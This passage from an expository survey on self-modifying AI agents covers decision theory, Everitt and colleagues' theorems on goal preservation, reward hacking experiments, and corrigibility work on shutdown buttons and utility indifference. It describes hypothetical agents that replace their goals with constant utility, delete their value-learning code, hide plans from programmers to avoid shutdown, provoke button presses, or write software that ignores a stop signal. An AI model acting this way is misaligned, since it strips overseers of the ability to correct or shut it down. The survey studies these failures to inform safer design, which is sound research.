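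The plan fails if Omega sticks to its rule regardless of the consequences to itself. Soares replied that the Omega in the game transparently does stick to it, and that other strategies might work against an Omega that had not credibly committed to the rule.

Another reader pointed out that people cannot stop their brains from giving off heat either. Someone answered that a person could sit in a bath of ice water or take a sedative, and others could verify this. That is a fair point about physical agents, since a robot with arms may be able to reach its own hardware through ordinary actions, but a Botworld robot has no command that does so.

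### Choosing a successor's decision rule

These games reward an agent for the program it runs as well as for its actions. Philosophers have studied a similar situation since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a problem he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. One box contains $1,000, and a second, closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the closed box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box.

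Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best expected effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the closed box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, so the agent should take both.

Suppose the predictor works by reading the agent's program and is right 99% of the time, and that the agent knows this and can rewrite its program beforehand. Rewriting the program then changes what the predictor will see. A successor that takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one that takes both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a successor that does not follow causal decision theory in this game. Some payment is worthwhile whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

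The agent wants money both before and after the rewrite, but the rewrite changes part of its decision rule. The causal decision theorist would choose a successor that takes one box if the predictor reads its program after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor read it before. In the second case the rewrite cannot change the prediction, so a successor that left the $1,000 behind would only lose money.

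Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against causal decision theory. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended the theory in 1978, accepted that irrational people will get rich if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it well. On their view, taking both boxes is still rational, and a rational agent may sometimes have good reason to make itself irrational. Even so, the calculation shows that a causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself would not always keep its decision rule.

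An agent using the same reasoning could win the Precommitment game. Omega inspects Rob after Rob has had time to rearrange its registers, so the rearrangement causes the trade. A causal decision theorist that understood this, and had an action for changing its memory, would make the change and collect $100. AIXItl fails because it has no such action, so its failure is not evidence against causal reasoning.

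Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's usual mixture "explicitly causal". It treats the agent's actions as inputs to the environment, so an action by itself gives no evidence about which environment the agent is in. They contrast this with a variant that uses one mixture to predict both actions and percepts, where an action raises the weight of every hypothesis that made it likely. They see this variant as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world.

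AIXI might nevertheless take only the closed box if it played Newcomb's problem many times. It sees what was in the closed box only after it chooses, so a perfect predictor gives it the same percepts as a machine that fills the box after the choice. AIXI's mixture includes the hypothesis that it faces such a machine, and under that hypothesis taking only the closed box causes the million to appear.

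AIXI cannot use this stand-in if the closed box is made of glass. In a single round, it would see what is in the box before choosing, and no later action can change a percept it has already received. It would therefore take both boxes, and a predictor that foresaw this would leave the glass box empty. To get the million, AIXI would have to change its program to one that leaves the $1,000 behind, and do so before the predictor reads it, but none of its actions can change its program.

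## Actions that choose the next program or utility function

An obvious way to let the agent modify itself is to give it an action that changes its program. Everitt and colleagues built a model in which every action also chooses the rule that will select the next action, so the agent has to choose a successor at each step. The agent is still separate from its environment.

### Actions with two parts

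At step t, the agent outputs a pair (wₜ, pₜ₊₁), where wₜ is an ordinary world action, such as a chess move, and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will choose the pair at step t + 1. A history records both parts, so it begins w₁p₂e₁w₂p₃e₂. Here p₂ comes before the percept e₁ because the agent chooses its next policy before it receives the percept.

The agent stays as it is by naming its current policy again. A policy that always names itself is called non-modifying. If only one name is available, this model reduces to the standard one.

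The names could be any labels, but computer programs are a natural choice, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy. A program that doesn't modify itself then has to output its own code at every step. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the theorem as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions.

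The model can now represent the Mars rover's collision as an action that drives the rover forward and specifies whatever policy the damaged computer will follow.

In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and at each step it acts optimally by its current utility function. The agent can still bring about any change in its behaviour by changing its goal, because in the standard model every policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function returns 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.

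### Why some policies have no name

The agent outputs a name for its next policy because there are too many policies for it to output the policy itself, which would be simpler. A policy assigns an action to every history. If actions could contain any policy, histories would contain them too, so with N policies there would be at least N histories. With at least two possible actions after each history, there would then be at least 2ᴺ policies. This is a contradiction, because 2ᴺ is always larger than N, even when N is infinite.

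For the same reason, every system of names leaves some policies out. Suppose every policy had a name. Fix one world action w and one percept e, and consider the one-step history wpe for each name p. Define a contrary policy that, after each history wpe, gives a different output from the policy named p. The contrary policy would also have a name, say d, so after the history wde it would have to give a different output from its own, which is impossible.

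The agent might therefore be unable to choose the best policy because that policy has no name. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy. They take the best policy of the standard model, in which the agent chooses only world actions, and extend it so that it also outputs its own name at every step. Adding a name gives the agent new actions, so they have to check that the extended policy is still optimal.

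Self-modification does not give the agent any new way to affect the world. A chain of policies, each choosing the next, still produces one world action after each sequence of percepts, and a single fixed policy could produce the same actions. In this model, then, the ability to self-modify never raises the best value the agent can achieve, and it can do harm.

### Two ways to predict later actions

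To evaluate a pair, the agent must predict its later actions. A realistic prediction takes each later action from the policy the agent will have at that step. An ignorant prediction takes every later action from the policy the agent is now evaluating, regardless of which successors that policy names. Both use the same beliefs about percepts, and they are identical if the policy is non-modifying.

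The robot that overclocked its processor made an ignorant prediction, because it expected to press the red button afterwards. With a realistic prediction, it would have expected the scrambled program to press the blue button and chosen to work.

Everitt and colleagues write that agents are typically ignorant if their design assumes that actions never affect the agent itself. However, an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could also choose its actions by the ignorant calculation, if it doesn't use that model when it evaluates them.

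Common learning algorithms differ in a similar way. Q-learning updates its table as if the program will take the best-looking action next. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the program actually takes next, so its estimates reflect the program's real behaviour. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call realistic agents "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, and call agents that choose each action as if they will control all the later ones "TI-ignoring". They suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and that Q-learning may be TI-ignoring.

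*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this difference. An agent on its way to gold can drink whisky, which makes it act mostly at random afterwards. Algorithms like Q-learning ignore this change to their later behaviour, while algorithms like SARSA learn to avoid the whisky.

### Three ways to value the future

The agent also needs a utility function to judge the future it predicts. If it can change its utility function, it could use its current one or its later ones. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they make these two choices. In the table, hₖ is the history up to step k with the names left out, uₖ is the agent's utility function at step k, and the sums run over all k from the present step t onwards.

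| Agent | Value it maximises | Prediction of later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | ignorant |
| Ignorant | expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | ignorant |
| Realistic | expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | realistic |

A hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have just after acting. The other two agents judge the whole future by their present utility function and differ only in how they predict their own future actions.

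Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can work or idle at each step. Under its original utility function, working is worth 0.6 per step and idling is worth 0, so working forever is worth 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + … = 1.2. The agent is about to work, and it can also switch to a utility function that always returns 1.

For the hedonistic agent, switching is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. This is more than 1.2, so it switches.

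The ignorant agent expects to keep working whether or not it switches, and it judges that work by its original utility function. Both options are worth 1.2 to it, so it may choose either.

The realistic agent has to predict what its successor would do. The new utility function doesn't determine this, because the successor would value working and idling equally. If the successor would idle, switching is worth 0.6 for the present step and nothing after that, which is less than the 1.2 from refusing, so the agent refuses. If the successor would work with probability q at each step, switching is worth 0.6 + 0.6q. This is below 1.2 whenever q is less than 1, so the agent refuses if there is any chance that its successor will idle.

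Everitt and colleagues measure the performance of all three agents by the original utility they can really expect. If the ignorant agent switches and its successor idles, its performance is 0.6, although it expected 1.2.

### Theorem 14: hedonistic agents change their goals

By Theorem 14, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to choose, at every step, the utility function that always returns 1. Utilities never exceed 1, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always chooses the constant function gets this value, whatever it does in the world. The theorem also holds for hedonistic agents that predict their later actions realistically, since those actions don't affect the value.

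The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designer intends it to look for good moves, but a bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent enters the command and then has no reason to play well.

The theorem shows that switching is optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. A hedonistic agent that can already be sure of a utility of 1 at every step gains nothing by switching. The theorem also doesn't establish what the agent does after switching. It might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

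*Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch, 2012) examined similar agents using the "Simpleton Gambit", a bargain devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The agent receives maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a machine that always takes the same action. An agent that judges each moment by the utility function it has at that moment accepts if the later gain outweighs what it gives up when it switches. An agent that judges its whole history by its final utility function always accepts.

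The problem still concerns researchers who want agents to set their own goals. *Subjective functions* (2025) lists resistance to self-deception among the properties such agents should have, since without it they might make every state infinitely rewarding.

### Theorem 15: ignorant agents are indifferent

Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in the successor they name after one particular history. An ignorant agent gives them the same value. It ignores the successor, so it predicts the same later actions in both cases. Percepts and utilities do not depend on which names the agent has chosen, so the predicted futures are equally good.

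An ignorant agent therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. If an action both opens a door and wipes the agent's memory, the agent values it the same as an action that only opens the door. Whether the agent keeps a good policy may depend on how its program breaks ties, and its performance can be arbitrarily bad.

### Theorem 16: realistic agents choose good successors

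Theorem 16 applies to a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy and may replace it any number of times. Whatever percepts arrive, the agent's current policy always chooses an action that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen at that point.

The proof is by induction. The initial policy chooses the first pair optimally by assumption. Suppose that the policy in force at some step chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would act badly after one particular percept. The agent could take the same world action but name its initial policy instead, which would do at least as well after every percept and better after that one. In the model, the agent gives every percept a positive probability, so naming the bad successor has a strictly lower expected value, and an optimal policy will not name it. The next policy therefore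 also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

Suppose a successor would idle forever if a red light came on at the end of the present step, and would otherwise work as usual. The agent thinks the light has a 1% chance of coming on. In the example with discount factor 0.5, naming this successor lowers expected utility by 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.006, and even this tiny loss is enough for a perfect maximiser to reject it.

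*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a shorter proof. If the agent expects to lose δ at step t, that loss is γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to the first step. An agent that starts with an optimal policy has no expected loss at the first step, so δ must be zero. The same calculation shows that an agent that starts only nearly optimal may get much worse over time.

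If the chess player is realistic, it will not exploit its bug. It can predict that a successor with the constant utility function would have no reason to win, so entering the command would lead to fewer wins.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since these agents maximise the same quantity used to measure their performance. The theorem also shows that the guarantee holds through a long chain of successors, each chosen by the one before.

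The agent may still modify itself, provided the successor is equally good. For example, it could switch to a faster program that makes the same choices, but it has no reason to prefer it because the model does not count computing time.

Realistic prediction also helps an agent that cannot prevent a change. A commenter on Heinisch's post described an agent that chooses A or B twice. By its original values, AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. Between the two choices, another program swaps the values of AA and AB in the agent's memory. An ignorant agent chooses A because it expects to choose A again. Its successor then chooses B, and the result is worth −1 by the original values. A realistic agent knows that its successor will choose B in either case, so it chooses B the first time and gets 1.

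Another commenter proposed an agent that reasons this way and described it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game with each other.

### Hibbard's earlier result

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proved a weaker result four years before Theorem 16. Hibbard had proposed utility functions that give an agent no reason to falsify its own observations, and asked whether the agent would exchange such a function for a worse one. Hibbard's agent also outputs both an action and the policy that will act next, and it chooses the pair with the highest value based on realistic predictions of its successors' actions.

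Under Proposition 4, this agent keeps its policy after every history if the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent switches to another policy because that policy is strictly better. Then, after some possible observation, the other policy must choose a better pair than the agent's own. But by definition the agent's own policy chooses the best available pair after every history, so no other policy can choose a better one.

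This proof shows only that no change is a strict improvement. An agent might still replace its policy with one of equal value, so Hibbard adds a tie-breaking rule: if one of the best pairs keeps the current policy, the agent chooses that pair. Hibbard defends the rule by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing itself for no gain.

Proposition 4 therefore shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but not that every optimal policy is safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would also hold for ignorant agents. In the example with work and idling, the ignorant agent sees a tie at 1.2, so with Hibbard's rule it would keep its utility function even though it does not understand what a switch would do. Theorem 16 doesn't need this rule, because a realistic agent doesn't see a tie between a good successor and a bad one. Everitt and colleagues consider Theorem 16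 more relevant to safety, because a designer wants to know that things cannot go wrong.

Hibbard explains that Proposition 4 still allows the agent to improve its predictions. The agent can do this without changing its policy, by comparing its models with past observations.

### What the guarantee assumes

The agent in Theorem 16 is assumed to know which policy each name stands for and how that policy would behave. Everitt and colleagues call it an important next step to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn the consequences of self-modification. They also assume that the agent can make any named modification at any time. They argue that their result also holds for agents with fewer options, since such agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

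But an agent with fewer options may also know less. A real rover can hit a rock without knowing that the collision will change its program. It may correctly predict how it would act after every modification it recognises and still damage itself by driving. Tětek and colleagues add that if an agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define which of its actions count as self-modification.

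The theorem also assumes that percepts and utilities depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on which successor it names. The Precommitment game violates this assumption because Omega drops its cargo only if Rob is running a certain program.

Suppose a sponsor pays the working agent to adopt the constant utility function, and the payment raises the value of the present step from 0.6 to 1. If the successor would idle, switching is now worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent refuses, because working forever is worth 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.3, the agent accepts, because working forever is worth about 0.86 (0.6/0.7). It gives up its goal even though it predicts the consequences correctly and judges them by its original utility function.

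Everitt, Hutter and colleagues divide this assumption into three parts for agents with a modifiable reward function. The reward function must not directly affect the world, must not carry information about how the world will behave, and must not assign rewards to its own later versions. If the first part fails, an agent may change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. If the second fails, an agent may change its reward function because it could learn something useful from its user's reaction.

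Where the assumption holds, designers do not have to make the utility function penalize self-modification. This helps because it may be hard to write a penalty that forbids harmful changes but allows a rewrite that makes the program faster.

The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach through its own choices. Suppose the agent never presses a certain button. A successor that always works and never presses the button, but would idle forever if it did, is as good as any other. Everitt and colleagues note that such flaws should never affect what the agent does. However, this holds only if the machine carries out the actions its policy selects. If a fault pressed the button, the successor would start to idle, and the agent would have had no reason to reject that successor beforehand.

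Finally, the theorem does not establish whether the original utility function is good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes Everitt and colleagues' work as a study of decisions that takes the evaluation of outcomes as given. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it.

### Judging changes by current values in practice

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) write in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that earlier work on agents that judge changes by their current values, including the theorems above, did not evaluate the idea in practice. They tested it on reward hacking, in which a learner earns more reward while doing worse at the task its designers intended.

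Their method applies to standard reinforcement learning programs that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the learner for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without it. It then estimates how much reward each copy would earn, using the learner's current reward model and value estimates. The learner stores the experience only if the estimate for the copy trained on it is at least as high.

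This test resembles a realistic agent's choice of successor because it evaluates the changed learner's predicted behaviour by the learner's current values. However, learning from experience is not self-modification in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

In one task, a learner is supposed to move a box upwards. It first trains in a version with no way to cheat. In the full version, a cell at the bottom gives an extra 5 points when pressed, and an ordinary learner collects these points by pushing the box down repeatedly. With the test, the learner rejects the experiences that would lead it to do this, because it currently estimates that moving the box up is better.

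In four such grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, the ordinary learners hacked their rewards. Learners with the test had no access to the true reward but performed about as well as learners trained on it.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the learner before and after each single training step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. The learner's behaviour changed only after its value estimates had begun to favour the hack, and the test relied on those same estimates. Training the copies for many steps shows where an experience would lead while the learner still has its original values.

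The test may have been necessary in only a few of the tasks. A simpler learner that froze its reward model after initial training and accepted every experience matched the learners trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This also fits the theory, since freezing the reward model is a way of judging the future by present values. But the simpler learner did badly where its frozen model contained errors, and in one task it began to hack the reward.

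The method also needs initial experience that is free of hacking. Without it, the method did no better than the ordinary learner in the box task, although 300 steps of safe training were enough in all ten runs. If the initial reward model already rewards the wrong behaviour, that behaviour will pass the test.

In most of the experiments, the method used the true rules of the environment to predict what each copy would do. In the box task alone, Opryshko and colleagues replaced these rules with a model learned from data, and the learner still avoided the hack. In another task, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and the test worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

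## When a goal-preserving agent still changes or locks itself

Even a realistic agent may remove a part of itself that its designers meant it to keep, or protect a goal that they want to correct.

### Discounting that reverses a preference

Everitt and colleagues assume a constant discount factor. Suppose instead that an agent gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + d). Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to model people. At step 2, the agent will choose between a reward of 0.5 at once and one of 0.8 at step 3.

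At step 0, the earlier reward is worth 0.5/3, or about 0.167, and the later one 0.8/4 = 0.2, so the agent plans to wait. At step 2, the earlier reward is worth 0.5 and the later one 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the agent takes the earlier one, although it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a human example in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next day.

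If the agent can choose its successors at step 0, it gains 0.2 − 0.167 = 0.033 by binding them to wait, and it would give up that much immediate reward to do so. It could also rewrite its discounting so that a reward at step k has a weight of 1/(1 + k), whatever the current step is. The weights at steps 2 and 3 then stay at 1/3 and 1/4, so the successor waits and has no reason to change its discounting again.

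The agent correctly foresees the consequences of replacing its own rule and still replaces it. This is a failure of reflective stability, like that of a causal decision theorist that expects a predictor to read its program.

Lattimore and Hutter identified the discount schemes that avoid the problem. They let the agent use a different list of weights at every step, and call the scheme time-consistent if the agent never changes its plans in any environment. They prove that a scheme is time-consistent exactly when each step's weights for the rewards still to come are a constant multiple of the first step's weights for those rewards. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the agent's choices. But if the relative weight of two steps changes, there is always a pair of rewards that the agent will rank differently later. In the example, step 2 has 4/3 the weight of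 step 3 when seen from step 0, and twice its weight when seen from step 2. The preference therefore reverses whenever the later reward is between 4/3 and 2 times the earlier one, as in the example, where 0.8 is 1.6 times 0.5.

If the weights on future rewards depend only on the delay, geometric discounting (a constant factor γ) is the only consistent scheme, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Weights that depend only on the absolute time step are also consistent. For example, an agent with a fixed lifetime counts every reward before step m fully and ignores the rest.

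AIXI's planning formula has a fixed last step, so it is consistent. But designers may not know how long an agent will run, and might instead have it always look h steps ahead. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), Hutter warned that this moving horizon can lead to inconsistent strategies.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If the agent counts only the present step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 values the first four opportunities at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it collects at the third step.

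The agent that waits forever wrongly expects to collect the reward at the next step. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows it is inconsistent could treat its future selves as opponents in a game and look for an equilibrium, a policy from which none of these selves would gain by deviating alone. They prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but there may be more than one. In this example, one equilibrium collects the reward at odd steps and another at even steps.

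An agent that can modify itself can also shorten its successors' horizons. *value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that looks N steps ahead and therefore wants each successor to look one step less far ahead than the last. This would help the agent that keeps waiting, because its successor would care only about the second step and would collect 2/3. However, the agent would care about nothing after N steps, which is a problem if it is meant to run for years.

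Inconsistent discounting does not always cause trouble. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a simulated relative of AIXI with several hyperbolic discount rates. The agent acted inconsistently at only one rate, where it put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth without serious problems, presumably because few strategy games reward endless delay. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

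### Goals that are still being learned

Designers who cannot write down the right utility function may want the agent to learn it, as Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that currently gives high ratings to outcomes with many cheap animatronic figures imitating happy people. The system predicts that more training data would lower these ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. Removing the value-learning part of its program would therefore result in more figures, so it rates that action highly. Designers could try to protect this part of the code, but Soares thinks such protection would be hard to trust once the system could model itself and consider self-modification.

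An agent can also avoid learning without changing its code. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives equal probability to two value systems, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which system is correct, in which case it will act on the answer. By its current values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

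The agent goes wrong because it judges its later actions by its present values. Judging this way also stops a realistic agent from adopting a utility function that always returns 1. Armstrong fixes the problem by judging each possible future by the values that are correct in that future. A cake is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if the answer is "death". Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

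This repair fails if the agent can predict the answer but does not change its values until it hears the answer. Suppose it knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would give up some utility to hear the answer.

Armstrong therefore adds a condition, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a utility function is correct. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must then already value only cakes. The condition must also hold given any fact. Otherwise, an agent that did not yet know which option was easier might meet the condition and still avoid being told that the harder one was right, because avoiding this would leave both value systems equally likely. Armstrong grants that it is unclear how to build an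 agent that meets the condition.

Another approach gives the agent a fixed goal that refers to the learning process. *Updating Utility Functions* considers an agent that maximises whatever utility function its learning would reach in the limit. This agent has reason to gather information about that function and to keep its options open in the meantime. Learning no longer threatens the agent's goal, because it changes only the agent's beliefs about what that goal is. The agent would still resist any attempt to give it a different goal.

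An agent might also influence what it learns. *reward function learning the value function* points out that a learning process has different properties when the agent can influence it. In Armstrong's example, an agent that learns from people's answers could ask leading questions, or ask when people are tired.

An agent that freezes its value learning does so to protect its current goal. This replaces its decision procedure, which included the learning rule, so the original design is not reflectively stable. An agent whose fixed goal is to satisfy the function it is learning avoids this instability.

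### Exploration that does not pay

An agent that always maximises expected utility may stop experimenting too early and keep a wrong model of the world. Designers can make it explore more. Under ε-exploration, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε. Under Thompson sampling, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Everitt and colleagues write that such schemes typically lower expected utility, so realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring.

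In the two-lever machine with a discount factor of 0.5, the left lever is worth 1 and a trial of the right lever is worth 0.875. If the agent's designers have added a rule that makes it try the right lever once, the agent expects to gain 0.125 by deleting the rule before it applies.

The value of the trial depends on the agent's belief that the right lever works with probability 1/4. If the designers think the probability is 1/2, they value the trial at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and want the agent to make it. But the agent decides whether to keep the rule using the same beliefs that the rule is meant to correct.

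Deleting the rule is a failure of reflective stability. Theorem 16 doesn't exclude it, because the theorem applies only when the initial policy is optimal by the agent's own beliefs, and a policy with this rule is not. If those beliefs are accurate, the deletion is an improvement.

### Resistance to correction

Reflective stability can have the unwanted effect of making a realistic agent resist the correction of a mistaken utility function. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. They doubt that penalties for deceiving the programmers would be enough, since the agent would still have a reason to look for deceptions that the penalties do not cover.

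In a simple case with a shutdown button, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The function U_N rewards its normal task, and U_S rewards shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers will press the button with probability 1/2. If the agent does not interfere, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Hiding its plans would lower the value of its work to 9 but reduce the chance of a press to 1/10. The expected value would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent hides its plans.

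Making shutdown more valuable can create the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent does better by provoking the programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to provoke them.

The main proposed remedy is utility indifference, which adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. If a is the agent's first action, its utility is

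U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E stands for the expected value. If the agent does not interfere, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so it expects 10 with or without a press. If it hides its plans, it expects 9 in both cases, so it no longer has a reason to hide them. After a press, the agent's second action cannot change f, so the agent simply maximises U_S and shuts down.

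*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced indifference for an AI that people can destroy with explosives. Armstrong's 2015 paper extends it to changes of goal. When an agent switches from utility function u to v, its utility becomes v − E[v | switch] + E[u | no switch]. The agent pursues u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. This would also remove a value learner's incentive to avoid the updates its designers intended.

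### Successors without a shutdown button

Arbital's *Utility indifference* states a stricter aim, that the agent should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. The formula above does not achieve this. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Suppose this takes a little extra time, so the agent's work is worth 9.9 instead of 10. After a press, U_S is 2 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running.

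If the agent writes the safe software, f is 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, and it expects 9.9 whether or not the button is pressed. If it writes the unsafe software, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and it expects 10 either way, so it writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however much damage U_S assigns to the unsafe software, because f fully compensates for the damage.

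When the agent rewrites its own code, it will likewise give up its shutdown behaviour for any gain in U_N, so that behaviour is not reflectively stable. It is hard to say how much the agent should sacrifice to keep it, since an agent that put preserving it above everything else might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

*Human Control* (2023) explains that an indifferent agent effectively assumes nobody will tell it to shut down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Armstrong showed indifference is in a sense equivalent to ignorance, where an agent acts as if some event were certain not to happen. An agent that plans this way has no reason to prepare its successors for the event.

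The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. In another example from *Corrigibility*, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] would rise to 10. The compensation would raise the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it expects 10 with it and only 5 without it.

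Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might not keep its indifference. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids the problem with successors, though it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs. Armstrong was less confident in 2015. He wrote that the agent might create subagents that lack the updating mechanism, but that a small change to the method might fix this.

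*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent with a different design would pass its shutdown behaviour on to its successors, because it has an incentive to protect the reward function that contains this behaviour. The argument depends on several conditions, including that the agent's normal task gives it no reason to manipulate the shutdown button.

A rival approach makes the agent uncertain about its utility function. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to let a person turn it off. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this reason can disappear if the designers make a mistake in how the agent interprets what it learns. In Carey's games, a system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A faulty system ignores instructions to shut down, and in half of these cases the human loses 50 points. The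 expected loss is therefore 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the human could gain at best.

Forcing the system to obey the shutdown instruction let the human earn 0.9 points on average. But when Carey gave the system a path that avoided the button, the faulty version took it, and the human could again expect to lose.

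## Environments that can read or write the agent

In most of the models so far, only the agent could replace its program, and its percepts did not depend on which program it chose. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed these protections in two papers in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference volume edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's program. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau then let the agent falsify its own percepts and let the environment rewrite the program. Most of the papers' claims are "statements" with "arguments", because theorems with proofs would have needed much more formalism and space.

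### Four agents with different goals

Both papers compare four variants of AIXI, which have different utility functions and give different weights to future steps.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts first show that the goal is reached, otherwise 0 | all steps, with the weight halving at each one |
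| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the percept correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | minus the total weight of all environments that still fit the history | only the step that is m steps away |

AIXI is a reward-seeker. The knowledge-seeker gains utility whenever a percept contradicts some of its hypotheses. For example, if the remaining hypotheses have a total weight of 0.3 and an experiment eliminates hypotheses with a total weight of 0.1, its utility rises from −0.3 to −0.2.

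The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker have nearly opposite goals. A blank wall suits the prediction-seeker because it is easy to predict, while the knowledge-seeker looks for percepts it cannot predict.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring begin with a realistic agent that can rewrite its program in private. They argue that it never needs to, because it can imitate any program that would earn more.

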